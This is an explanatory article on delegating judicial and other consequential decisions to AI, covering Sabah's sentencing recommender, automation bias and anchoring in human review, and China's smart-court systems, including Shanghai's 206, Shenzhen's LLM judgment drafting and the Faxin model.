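# Delegating court verdicts and other consequential decisions to AI

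## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Courts, welfare agencies, immigration offices and armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that the law assigns to a person. Some systems only search old cases, while others propose a prison term or write the judgment that a judge then signs. Delegation here means letting a machine's output wholly or partly settle a decision for which a person remains formally responsible. It ranges from a judge glancing at a suggestion to an office where nobody checks the output.

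In February 2020, for example, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah, used an AI system's recommendations when sentencing two people who had pleaded guilty to drug offences. Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020) reported the sentencing, by Jessica Ombou Kakayun on 19 February, as a first for the Malaysian judiciary. *Artificial intelligence is helping courts in Sabah decide jail time* (Ker, 2020) reports that she gave one defendant the nine months in prison that the system recommended, and the other twelve months instead of the recommended ten. The man who got twelve months had possessed 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The University of Oxford's *Malaysia* (2026), a survey of AI in the country's criminal justice system, records that the court wanted to deter other offenders, and that the High Court later cut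 the sentence without explaining why.

The software drew on sentences from 2014 to 2019. Liew reports in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* that the region's Chief Judge later described the inputs as employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. The software returns a recommendation within minutes. The Chief Judge acknowledged that these inputs may miss what is unique to a case, which he said is why judges may depart from the recommendation.

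In law, the magistrate decided both cases, and Malaysia has described the system to the United Nations as a "non-binding guideline for judges". But the machine's figure was known in court before she had settled on her own, so it bore on the defendant's decision as well as hers. David Wong, then the senior judge of the region, told reporters with approval that the defendant had heard the likely sentence and could then choose whether to keep his guilty plea.

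### Five degrees of delegation

It helps to separate five steps, which run from less machine to more.

1. The machine finds information. It searches precedents, summarises a file or sorts evidence, and a person does the rest. In a survey that *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites, 30% of the 112 US federal judges who responded used AI for legal research.
2. The machine recommends an outcome, as in Kota Kinabalu. A risk score does something close to this: it is a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will reoffend or fail to appear in court, and the judge draws the conclusion.
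3. The machine drafts the reasons. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can summarise files, answer questions and draft rulings, have made this easy. A person reads, edits and signs.
4. The machine decides unless a person objects. Its output takes effect by default: a demand for repayment, say, that goes out on Friday if no official stops it.
5. The machine decides with no review. A person may hear an appeal later, but nobody looks at the case before the decision binds.

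A system that informs or recommends while a person formally decides is usually called decision support. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, the British politician and former part-time judge Robert Buckland put most, if not all, court uses of AI in that class. One institution can also combine several steps, as in what China calls "smart courts", where filing, research, drafting and supervision run on shared digital and AI systems.

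The list does not rank the steps by how much they can change a result. A search tool that misses the one precedent in the defendant's favour can settle a case while the judge believes she decided it alone. Buckland points out that even software that only allocates cases may influence an outcome, because it sends a file to a judge with a particular expertise or bias.

The boundary between what a judge may and may not delegate is hardest to maintain in drafting. A committee that advises New York's courts has concluded that a judge may delegate drafting, but not judgment, to AI, and should independently validate the output before relying on it. That distinction is clear in principle, but writing out the reasons for a decision is one way a judge discovers that they do not hold, and a judge who edits a fluent draft may never discover this. Long before LLMs existed, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens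 (2000) made the general point in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes the work people do as well as reducing it. For example, a magistrate with a blank form has to ask what the offence deserves, but once "10 months" is on the screen, it is easier to ask whether 10 months is acceptable.

### How human review goes wrong

Reliance is how far the outcome follows the machine's output rather than the person's own examination of the case. An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, such as the twelve-month sentence in Kota Kinabalu. These two terms are neutral, while the others name ways the human part of the arrangement can fail.

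Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The formal definition also covers errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, takes this definition from Mosier and colleagues.

Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes errors as hardest to catch when the system is generally reliable and the person is doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift. A magistrate with a busy list may work under similar conditions. A complacent magistrate does not open the file, while one with automation bias may read the mitigating facts in it and still impose the recommended ten months.

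Anchoring is the pull of a first number or proposal on a later judgment. It can affect a decision even when a person overrides the machine. If a magistrate would have given eighteen months on her own but imposes twelve after seeing a machine's recommendation of ten, she has rejected the recommendation, but it has still shortened the sentence by six months. Written recommendations may have a similar effect. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people who receive a fluent, coherent recommendation put less effort into working out an alternative reading and are more likely to accept it uncritically.

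Nominal review is human approval given with too little time, information or authority to catch errors. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), says a reviewer also needs competence and independence. In the checklist, the EDPS warns that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design and on what happens in practice.

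Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken over part of it. The evidence is thin even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, found one direct study. In that study, 19 Polish endoscopists detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study did not use random assignment, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a prospective trial that found no change in skill.

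### Why agreement does not prove over-reliance

If a court reports that its judges follow the machine in 90% of cases, the judges may still be deciding for themselves. Judge and machine may each have reached the right answer from the same facts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that an agreement rate alone cannot distinguish this from real dependence.

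Suppose there are 100 bail cases, each with a right answer, either release or detain. A machine proposes the right answer in 90 cases and the wrong one in 10, and three judges see its proposals.

| | Correct proposals followed | Wrong proposals followed | Agreement rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 100 |
| Judge B | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 80 |
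| Judge C | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90 |

Judges A and B agree with the machine equally often, but A catches every error and B catches none. Judge C approves every proposal without opening the file and still does better than B, because B overrides only good advice. The column for wrong proposals distinguishes A from the other two, and that is the figure to look for in any study of reliance. Judge B is also realistic. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), notes that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, since some people accept its suggestions blindly and others reject them on principle.

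Participants in one recent experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), behaved rather like Judge B. The AI system gave correct advice in 75% of trials, and people overrode it in 30.5%. Most of these overrides were mistaken, since people rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. They accepted about 15 of every 25 of the system's errors. They responded correctly to the advice in roughly 64 of every 100 trials, and would have done so in 75 if they had accepted all of it.

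In the same experiment, adding explanations and a more detailed breakdown of the advice raised the share of correct responses from 61.8% to 66.9%. The share rose only because participants followed the system more often and its advice was usually right. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and it counts failure to tell good advice from bad as a separate source of loss.

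People do not always rely too heavily on AI advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams abandoned a correct answer because of AI advice only 1.7% of the time. They more often ignored good advice, which they did in 3.9% of the cases where it was available. But when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time.

A judge who accepts a machine's wrong proposal might have made the same mistake alone, in which case the machine did not change the decision. To check for this, researchers often ask people for a decision first, then show them the advice and let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reserves the term over-reliance for people who start out right, receive wrong advice and switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used such a sequence. But 20 of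 the 22 also used novices, so they provide little direct evidence about judges.

Court data are harder to interpret. If a judge sees the AI's proposal at the outset, there is no initial decision to compare with the final one, and there is no known correct sentence to check the decision against. The High Court's reduction of the twelve-month sentence in the Kota Kinabalu case suggests that the magistrate was wrong to override the proposal, but the evidence is weak because the court gave no reasons.

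The defence lawyer in that case, Hamid Ismail, feared that judges would defer to the AI. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he said in Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022), and he thought that young magistrates might accept its recommendation without question. The same report cites an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, which found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in only a third of cases. Some gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave higher ones for deterrence. This counts against wholesale rubber-stamping, but the recommendations may still have pulled sentences towards them in the other two thirds of cases, and the finding doesn't show how judges handled bad recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) draws on a wider literature and concludes that AI aids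 have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that researchers still know little about how judges respond to the advice.

### Why institutions delegate

Backlog is the most obvious motive for delegating verdicts to AI. Buckland notes that the Crown Courts of England and Wales ended 2022 with over 60,000 outstanding cases, and the Chief Judge in Malaysia complained that reading the past decisions lawyers submit takes at least an hour. Cost is a related motive, because a court that clears more cases with the same number of judges spends less on each. Consistency between judges matters more morally. Buckland cites one American judge who granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another who granted it to 88%, and it is hard to believe the applicants differed that much.

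Protection from blame is harder to document, since institutions have little reason to announce it. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, describes courts under attack for both their rulings and their slowness, and a judge there might well welcome a figure that someone else produced. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* raises a similar possibility about doctors, who may shift responsibility onto a system when they accept its guidance.

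A court that adopts such a system for speed and uniformity has a reason to want its judges to follow it, even if it tells them they are free not to. Wong assured the public that the Sabah system "will lead to consistency of sentencing", but it can do so only to the extent that magistrates follow it. A tool that judges set aside in two cases out of three will not make sentences much more uniform. The time savings also depend partly on magistrates relying on the system instead of studying the earlier cases themselves, where they might have noticed that it had learned the wrong pattern.

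## China's court systems: case matching, sentence prediction and deviation warnings

China's cabinet, the State Council, included smart courts in its 2016 plan for digital development, and in 2017 the Supreme People's Court issued a policy to speed up their construction. The new aim was to connect every court in the country. Some courts had already used sentencing software, which researchers at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government trace back to a court in Shandong province in 2006.

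Heavy caseloads were one reason. Around the same time, a judicial reform cut the number of judges by 43%, to about 120,000. Together they tried more than 20 million cases a year, which is at least 166 per judge, or more than three a week.

Before the reform, a judge's superior had to approve each judgment. The law professor Svetlicinii (2022) explains in *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system*, an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, that the reform abolished this approval and made judges personally responsible for their rulings. Courts then needed another way to ensure that similar cases ended in similar judgments, so the top court advised them to make judges check earlier cases. Software made these checks quick. It also let court leaders monitor individual judges, which restored some of the supervision that the reform had removed.

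The project also had an ideological motive. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, link it to Xi Jinping's judicial reforms, which made "fairness" and "justice" central. In his dissertation, *Smart courts, smart justice*, Papagianneas argues that China's political and intellectual elite believes justice must be scientific to be fair, and expects automation to make it so.

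### Matching a case to earlier ones

Before software can find similar cases, someone has to decide what makes two cases similar. Programmers could build on a method many Chinese courts already used, called "key factors trial", in which the judge breaks a dispute into separate facts and matches each fact to an element of the legal rule.

One system, for traffic accidents in Sichuan province, first extracts facts from the police record, such as the weather, the traffic lights and details of the driver. It links each fact to a legal rule, for example on the standard of care, and then searches tens of thousands of police decisions and judgments for the consequences that usually followed. It uses that pattern to propose a solution, which goes to an official or directly to people using an online mediation platform.

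Case matching can only compare facts that someone has recorded. If a driver crossed the centre line to avoid a child, and the record includes the crossing but not the child, the software will match him with careless drivers.

In 2017 the top court instructed judges to search for similar cases and report the results. According to Du and Yu, writing for the website China Justice Observer, judges present the results when the panel deliberates and in their trial report, or they file a separate search report with the case. If the search finds a "guiding case", which the top court has selected as a model, they must refer to it in reaching their judgment. They may also refer to other similar cases.

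It therefore matters which cases a judge searches. China's public database has held more than 91 million court documents, which show what other judges have done. The Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog about the top court, describes a newer collection of only 4,338 edited cases. The top court has reviewed and approved all of them, so they show a judge how it would like her to rule.

### The 206 system in Shanghai

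Shanghai's "206" system applies case matching to criminal prosecutions. The city's high court developed it with iFlytek, a Chinese speech and language technology company, which assigned about 300 technicians to the project. *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* (Cui, 2017), written by the court's president at the time, described AI in the courts as an established trend. Police, prosecutors and courts each have a version of 206. These versions are connected, and since December 2018 they have covered cases from the first police record to parole.

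In a theft case, for example, the police enter statements and other evidence, and language software extracts the facts. The system checks the evidence against a list of what the offence requires and flags gaps and contradictions. A prosecutor then opens the file. According to *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin's summary of their research, the software considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. It compares the case with past verdicts, and within minutes it shows similar cases, suggests whether to detain the suspect and predicts a likely sentence.

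At trial, courtroom screens display each piece of evidence as people mention it, and the system assesses whether the evidence as a whole meets the standard of proof. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that courts also use 206 and similar systems to propose sentencing ranges.

The predicted sentence is an estimate of what judges have usually done in such cases, which may not be what they should have done. If judges used to give unemployed thieves longer sentences, the system will predict a longer sentence for the next one too. Wu and Lin warn that such systems can repeat and amplify old patterns.

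Prosecutors can also use the prediction to negotiate. According to Wu and Lin, 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure in which suspects admit guilt in return for leniency. A prosecutor may tell a suspect that the AI system predicts three to five years in prison and offer to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty now.

In Kota Kinabalu, too, the defendant heard the machine's figure while he could still change his plea, and a senior judge praised this. Hearing the figure early helps a defendant only if it is sound or he can challenge it. If the correct range for this suspect were one to three years, but nobody had entered the victim's forgiveness into the system, the prosecutor's offer of three years would look like a concession even though it was the most he should have expected.

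### What the Shanghai figures show

Wu and Lin, who had access to data from Shanghai's procuratorate (prosecution service), report that cases with AI assistance took 23% less time to complete. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, and 65.6% of those made without it.

Wu and Lin read these figures as evidence of real improvement, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Their summary doesn't give the number of cases or the reason only some had AI support, and it mentions no random assignment. If prosecutors used the software mostly for routine thefts and handled complicated frauds without it, the AI-supported cases would have gone faster and met less resistance anyway.

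A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, and the software has no effect on either rate. If 86% of the AI-supported cases are simple but only 52% of the others are, judges will accept 75.8% of recommendations in the AI-supported group and 65.6% in the other. Wu and Lin report exactly these percentages, so a difference in case mix could produce their result even if the software had no effect.

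Differences between prosecutors could have a similar effect, since those who adopted the software early may have been better organised. If most of the AI-supported cases came later, any other change in how prosecutors and judges worked together would also look like a benefit of AI.

Even if the software caused the rise, the recommendations may not have improved. Judges in Shanghai have their own version of 206, and when a prosecutor and a judge both see predictions based on the same past verdicts, they will tend to agree, even when the prediction is wrong. To find out whether the recommendations improved or reliance on the software grew, researchers would need an independent judgment of what the sentences should have been.

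Wu and Lin's full study (2025), in *Access to technology, access to justice*, covers three settings in which prosecutors and judges use 206. It identifies problems with how officials use the system and with the accuracy of its output, and a 23% gain in speed is worth less if errors also increase.

### Anchoring, blame and the missing defence lawyer

One of three concerns Wu and Lin drew from their fieldwork is anchoring, in which prosecutors who see the system's number first find it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts call for a different sentence. This is plausible, but the summary includes no estimate of how many months the number changes a sentence by.

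They also worry that officials can avoid accountability. When a sentence turns out to be wrong, the prosecutor can blame the software, and its developer can blame the prosecutor for relying on it. The judicial reform was meant to make an identifiable judge answer for each ruling, and a shared system makes that harder.

Their remaining concern is that defence lawyers have no access to the system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often do not know that the prosecutor used it. This is arguably the most serious problem, because defence lawyers have the strongest motive to find errors in the prediction.

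Wu and Lin think procedure can reduce many of these risks. They propose that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI, and that the defence get access to the same tools. If judges also wrote down their initial opinions, researchers would have the baseline that court data usually lack.

The proposal would help less in plea cases. By the time such a case reaches the judge, the prosecutor has seen the prediction, the suspect may have pleaded guilty because of it, and the file contains a recommended sentence. A judge who reads that recommendation sees a version of the predicted sentence, even if she never opens 206. For the safeguard to work in these cases, prosecutors would also have to form their own view before seeing the prediction.

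### Deviation warnings

A similar-case search helps judges before they decide, while a deviation warning comes after they have drafted a judgment. Svetlicinii describes software that compares the draft with earlier similar cases and warns of any inconsistency, which the judge then has to explain. For example, if thieves in comparable cases usually get eight to twelve months, a four-month sentence in the draft might trigger a warning.

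The Supreme People's Court set out its policy on such tools in December 2022, in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Article 8 lists similar-case search among the tools for handling cases. Article 10 lists deviation warnings under court management, next to tools for detecting irregularities and preventing corruption. This placement suggests that the court sees the warnings as a way to supervise judges as well as to help them.

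There is a good case for deviation warnings. A judge who has taken a bribe may give an unusually lenient sentence, which a warning would expose. When an honest judge has to explain an unusual sentence, the explanation also gives the parties reasoning they can challenge on appeal.

But only a judge who departs from the usual range has to justify her decision, as some British immigration officials must when they reject a software recommendation. With three or more cases to finish each week, she may decide that a few months' difference in a sentence isn't worth the trouble. Staying close to earlier cases also protects her if someone later questions the ruling. Neither Svetlicinii nor the top court gives figures on how often warnings appear or how often judges change their drafts in response, so the size of this effect is unknown.

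### Must Chinese judges explain why they reject the machine?

In 2022 the EurAsian Times made a much stronger claim, reporting that Chinese judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its recommendation. It cited a journal article by Xu Jianfeng, the head of the top court's information centre. Chen reported on the same article that year in the South China Morning Post (*China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*) and wrote that AI had a role in every verdict.

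These reports are based on *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022). The article is mainly about engineering, particularly how to connect tens of thousands of information systems that different courts built and run separately. According to Xu and colleagues, the software catalogues files for judges, recommends legal provisions and similar cases, helps to draft documents and corrects errors in them. The English text doesn't mention any duty to consult AI or to explain rejecting its advice.

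Other claims also became larger in Chen's retelling. Xu and colleagues claim that smart courts can reduce judges' clerical work by more than 30%, which Chen reported as a cut of over a third in their average workload. They put the public's savings in travel time at 200,000 person-years, while Chen gave 1.7 billion working hours. The two figures match only if a person-year includes all 24 hours of every day. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the total would be 400 million hours.

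Xu and colleagues write that the systems are accessible from every judge's desk, but this does not establish that every judge must use them. The top court's rules for online operation, which China Daily (2022) published in English, require courts to build smart court systems.

The December 2022 Opinions contradict the press claim more directly. Article 5 bars AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and says its results are for reference only. Users may decide whether to accept AI assistance and may stop using it at any time. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the court's president, Zhang Jun, again stressed AI's assistive role in March 2026. By then, courts in Shenzhen were using a language model to draft judgments.

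Article 5 does not entirely settle the matter, because the top court issued it months after the press reports and it does not show what courts required before then. With Article 5 in force, a judge who declines an AI assistant can still have to report a search for similar cases, and court managers can run a deviation check on her judgment whether or not she used AI to write it. The prosecutors' version of 206 matches the press account more closely, because a prosecutor who orders an arrest against the system's advice may have to justify the decision or face a later accountability check.

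The article that journalists cited therefore does not support the claim that every Chinese judge must consult AI and explain any disagreement. Judges do have narrower duties to search, report and explain, which may discourage them from departing from the usual outcome.

### How much judges use the systems

*智慧法院建设中的实践难题与破解路径* (Ye, 2022), a field study of smart courts in one Chinese city, found that their use was limited despite strong promotion from above. Ye attributes the difficulties partly to weak motivation within the courts and partly to friction between legal and technical specialists.

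The way the top court measures progress may contribute to this gap. Since 2017 it has graded courts on building smart court systems. Xu and colleagues report that the national score rose from 72 in 2017 to 88 in 2020, then fell to 84 in 2021 because the criteria became stricter. A court can raise such a score by installing software that its judges rarely use. Xu and colleagues consider getting people to use a system harder than building it.

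Practice also varies by region. The top court promoted the reform while local courts experimented with their own products, and technical and legal standards came to differ across the country. Findings about prosecutors in Shanghai, where the authorities expect to use 206 in all criminal cases, may not apply to a rural court elsewhere.

Papagianneas argues that the reform's goals are hard to reconcile, although people within the Chinese system do not see them as contradictory. The Opinions, for example, leave the decision to the judge but promote tools that make her decisions more uniform and easier to supervise. If she uses her discretion often, sentences will become less uniform, and the software will show this to her superiors.

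The law gives defendants little help with these systems. Guo and Yang (2025) conclude in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* that China has not yet regulated judicial AI comprehensively. Article 6 of the Opinions lets the relevant authorities examine the systems and requires explanations that users can understand, but it gives defence lawyers no right to inspect the prediction that a prosecutor has shown their client.

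## Shenzhen: a language model that drafts judgments

In June 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court launched a system that writes the reasons for a judgment, going further than Shanghai's 206 system, which predicts sentences. The court says its system was the first in China to assist judges with large language models built for legal work. Shenzhen, a technology centre of 17 million people next to Hong Kong, has 1,173 judges in two tiers of courts.

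The research office of Hong Kong's legislature described the system in *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a briefing for members about to visit the city. The system covers 85 procedures in civil, criminal and administrative cases. Separate modules check new filings, organise the case file, prepare the judge for the hearing and draft documents. Another module links these and monitors the case's progress.

State media reported in 2024 that the courts had used the system in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases. This need not mean that it drafted 95% of the judgments. According to the Hong Kong briefing, it had helped to draft 160,000 judgments by March 2025, about nine months after the launch. Shenzhen's courts closed 87,000 civil and commercial cases in one quarter of 2024. At that rate, they would have closed about 260,000 in nine months. Even if every draft was for one of those cases,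 about four in ten cases had no draft. Some will have settled without a judgment, and in others the system may only have checked the filing.

### A loan dispute, from filing to draft

Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, from the state news agency Xinhua, includes a loan dispute before a senior judge, Fu Luqi. She described only the hearing. The steps before and after it come from the Hong Kong briefing, which describes cases in general.

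When the lender files the claim, the system checks whether the claim meets the standard for registration. It then sorts the papers into a structured file, analyses the dispute and prepares an outline for the hearing, using rules the court has built in. In Fu's case it found inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates, and she questioned the parties about them. During the hearing it records what both sides say, compares this with preset standards and flags anything still unclear. Fu said this helped her resolve a long-running dispute in one hearing.

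The judge then confirms the key facts and decides who wins. After she has decided, the model drafts a judgment that follows the top court's templates and gives reasons for her decision. She edits and signs it. Xinhua reports that preparing a document used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes.

Fu says the system made her look harder at the evidence. That is a benefit, but a state news agency is unlikely to pick a case in which the system missed something. Her example also shows how much the system contributes before the judge decides anything. If its outline leads with the interest rate and leaves out a doubtful signature, the signature may never come up at the hearing.

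### The judge decides and the model finds the reasons

In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) studied the Shenzhen court's use of a language model to write judicial opinions, which they describe as arguably the first systematic use of this kind in the world. They found that the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. They expect this pattern to last however good the technology becomes, because judges remain accountable for the ruling.

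The judge decides before the model writes. Drawing on behavioural research, Liu and Li argue that this order may amplify a judge's errors and biases by reinforcing what she already believed.

Suppose Fu had leaned towards the lender but had a doubt about the interest clause. If she wrote the judgment herself, she would have to explain the clause, and might find that she couldn't. If she instead tells the model that the lender wins, it will write a competent paragraph on why the clause is valid. She reads a better argument for her view than she had made herself, and her doubt fades. The model could have written an equally competent paragraph for the borrower, but she never asked for one. "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want," Liu says in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), and he thinks this convenience may reduce self-reflection.

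In Shenzhen, the model's draft follows the judge's initial decision, unlike in automation bias, where a person defers to the machine's output. The usual test of over-reliance checks whether people who start out right switch after bad advice. It would not detect a problem here, because the judge's first and final answers are the same. Any harm would come from cases where she would have changed her mind without the model.

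Liu and Li tested their argument in an experiment with real judges and call the evidence mixed. The argument is plausible but unproven, and the study does not prove that drafting software makes judges more biased. A direct test would give judges the same file, have half of them write their own reasons and the other half edit the model's, and count how many in each group changed their decision. The obvious first answer in that file would have to be wrong, because changing a decision is only an improvement if the first one was mistaken.

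The drafting module can also help a judge. She can spend the time she saves on the evidence, and a draft that reads badly may alert her to a weak decision. Judges delegated drafting to assistants long before language models existed, but an assistant who has read the file can tell the judge that the result looks wrong, whereas the module starts from the result.

Readers of a judgment may not be able to tell how much thought went into it. A 2026 article by Liu and Huijun Jia on AI-written judicial reasoning, listed on the University of Hong Kong's *Prof. John Zhuang Liu* page, is subtitled "Indistinguishable from Human, Devalued When Revealed". If appeal judges cannot tell AI-written reasoning from a human's, a well-written judgment gives them little evidence of whether the judge below worked through the problem.

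Liu founded the legal data group at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, which works with the court, and later helped draft its guidelines on AI agents. These ties give him unusual access and some reason to judge the system favorably, which makes his warning about it more credible.

The order of steps may also differ elsewhere. CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* describes a property case in Kunshan, near Shanghai, where Judge Zhao Yating generated more than 70% of the draft judgment with one click. She told the state broadcaster that "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory". A judge who had already decided the outcome would have little reason to say she was satisfied with it. She may have been speaking loosely, but her remark fits a court where the machine proposes the outcome and the judge approves it.

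### 744 cases per judge

In 2026 the Shenzhen court announced that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average in Guangdong province. In *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, Zheng reported the court's own figures and its plan to introduce the system in dozens more cities.

Other official accounts start from a higher caseload. Newsgd and China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) both repeat Xinhua's figure of nearly 600 cases per judge a year, while the court's later announcement implies 495 for 2024. Xinhua appears to have divided 700,000 cases by 1,173 judges, which gives 597. With the same number of judges, an average of 495 would mean about 580,000 cases.

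Neither account defines its terms, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. Xinhua may have used the 2023 caseload, or counted cases still open at the end of the year. Open cases alone probably don't explain the gap, because courts across China accepted only about 4% more cases in 2025 than they closed. The rise to 744 is 50% from a baseline of 495 but only 25% from a baseline of 597.

The table shows how much time a judge would have for each case at these caseloads if they worked 2,000 hours a year and spent all of them on cases. The national average comes from AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026).

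| | Cases per judge | Hours per case |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2024 | 354 | 5.6 |
| Guangdong, 2025 | 483 | 4.1 |
| Shenzhen, 2024 (court's figure) | 495 | 4.0 |
| Shenzhen, earlier year (Xinhua) | 597 | 3.4 |
| Shenzhen, 2025 | 744 | 2.7 |

A judge who finishes 744 cases a year completes about three every working day. On the court's figures, the time available for each case fell by about 80 minutes between 2024 and 2025. If the software saved 55 minutes of drafting per case, as Xinhua's figures would allow, the time left for reading, hearing and thinking still fell by about 25 minutes. This comparison favours the software, because judges already had it for half of 2024.

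This doesn't show that judges examined cases less carefully. The software also shortens reading and hearing preparation, so a judge might learn as much about a case in less time. Judges may have worked longer hours or had more help from assistants. The mix of cases also matters. Nationally, 29% of the cases that courts closed in 2025 concerned enforcement, where a court often has no new dispute to decide, and loan contracts were the most common type of civil dispute. A judge can responsibly deal with an uncontested credit card debt in 20 minutes. But the arithmetic does show that judges didn't spend all the time the software saved on scrutiny, because the court used at least part of it to handle more cases.

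The figures also don't show how much of the increase came from AI. Xinhua reported that Shenzhen closed 31% more civil and commercial cases from July to September 2024 than a year earlier, while the monthly number of cases closed per judge rose 48.5%, from 33 to 49. If both figures cover the same months, the number of judges in the calculation must have fallen by about 12%, so part of the rise per judge came from dividing the work among fewer people.

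Courts also changed how they count cases. According to an annex to the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report, courts have registered disputes before sending them to mediation since 2025. Previously, they registered only those that mediation had failed to settle. The top court removed successful mediations from both years' totals before comparing them. If Shenzhen did not do the same, its 2025 total includes cases that it would not have counted in 2024. Caseloads were growing nationally anyway, with courts across China closing 8.9% more cases than the year before. Shenzhen's increase is far larger, so the software may well have helped, but comparing one year with the next cannot show by how much. Pakistan's randomised trial of an AI assistant for judges is better suited to measuring this kind of effect.

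### Fewer appeals, but no error rate

The best official evidence on quality is the appeal rate. According to the Hong Kong briefing, whose figures run to March 2025, the system shortened the average case by 38 days and appeals fell by 24%. If judges had been signing careless drafts, more losing parties would probably have appealed.

But appeals also fell in courts that didn't have the system. Feng (2026) reports for Xinhua, in *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件*, that the national appeal rate in first-instance civil and commercial cases, mostly economic disputes, fell by 19.5% in 2025, to 2.88%. The Shenzhen and national figures don't cover exactly the same periods or types of case, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be unwise. Still, whatever reduced appeals elsewhere could account for most of the improvement in Shenzhen.

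A low appeal rate is also weak evidence that judgments are right. A borrower who reads three fluent pages on why he lost may give up even though the judge was wrong. If he appeals from one of Shenzhen's district courts, his case normally goes to the Intermediate Court, which built the system. The share of appealed judgments that the higher court overturns would be more informative, and a sample of cases that outside judges decided afresh, without seeing the model's reasons, would be better still. The official accounts give neither, nor do they give an error rate for the drafts.

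Independent tests of other models give grounds for caution. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had language models act as judges and found inconsistency and bias. Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* discusses LawBench, a set of tests for Chinese legal AI. The models did remarkably well at predicting court sentences, but substantially worse when they had to cite the right article of a law or apply it accurately. A judgment's reasons consist mostly of citing and applying the law. Neither test covered the Shenzhen system, which draws on the top court's legal database and may make fewer such errors.

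### The top court's own model

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced a model called Faxin. China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024) reported that the platform had gathered 320 million pieces of legal data, and that the court wanted it to speed up judges' work and give the public easier access to legal services. Sprick, a scholar of Chinese law in Cologne, says the training data came from four judicial databases, including almost 160 million published decisions and an internal service where court staff ask legal questions. The court's publishing house managed the project, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University developed the model with the company ModelBest.

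Faxin is marketed as a model that "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation". A judge in a loan dispute may never notice this. But Sprick argues that in a politically sensitive case she may be especially drawn to the model's guidance, because it lets her feel that she shares responsibility for a difficult decision. She would then be relying on a system designed to reflect political preferences. Sprick describes this as a risk and doesn't claim to have measured it. No public test results for Faxin exist.

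Sprick also cites an official report from 2023 that 98% of Chinese courts used generative AI and 91% used sentencing tools. These are percentages of courts rather than judges, so they are compatible with the limited use that Ye found.

### Rules for machines that act

Shenzhen has since moved on to AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry out the steps themselves. Given a single instruction, an agent might read a file, search for precedents, call other software and assemble a document. In spring 2026 the court and its academic partners published guidelines for such agents, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026).

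The main fear in the guidelines is that judging could become "hollowed out", for example if a judge orders an agent to generate the judgment and skips the fact-finding and legal reasoning. To prevent this, the guidelines ban agents from offering suggested rulings or one-click conclusions, and require the software to intercept requests for them. A person must confirm every key decision before the agent continues. This rule might allow the Kunshan judge's single click if she had decided the case first, but not if the software supplied the outcome.

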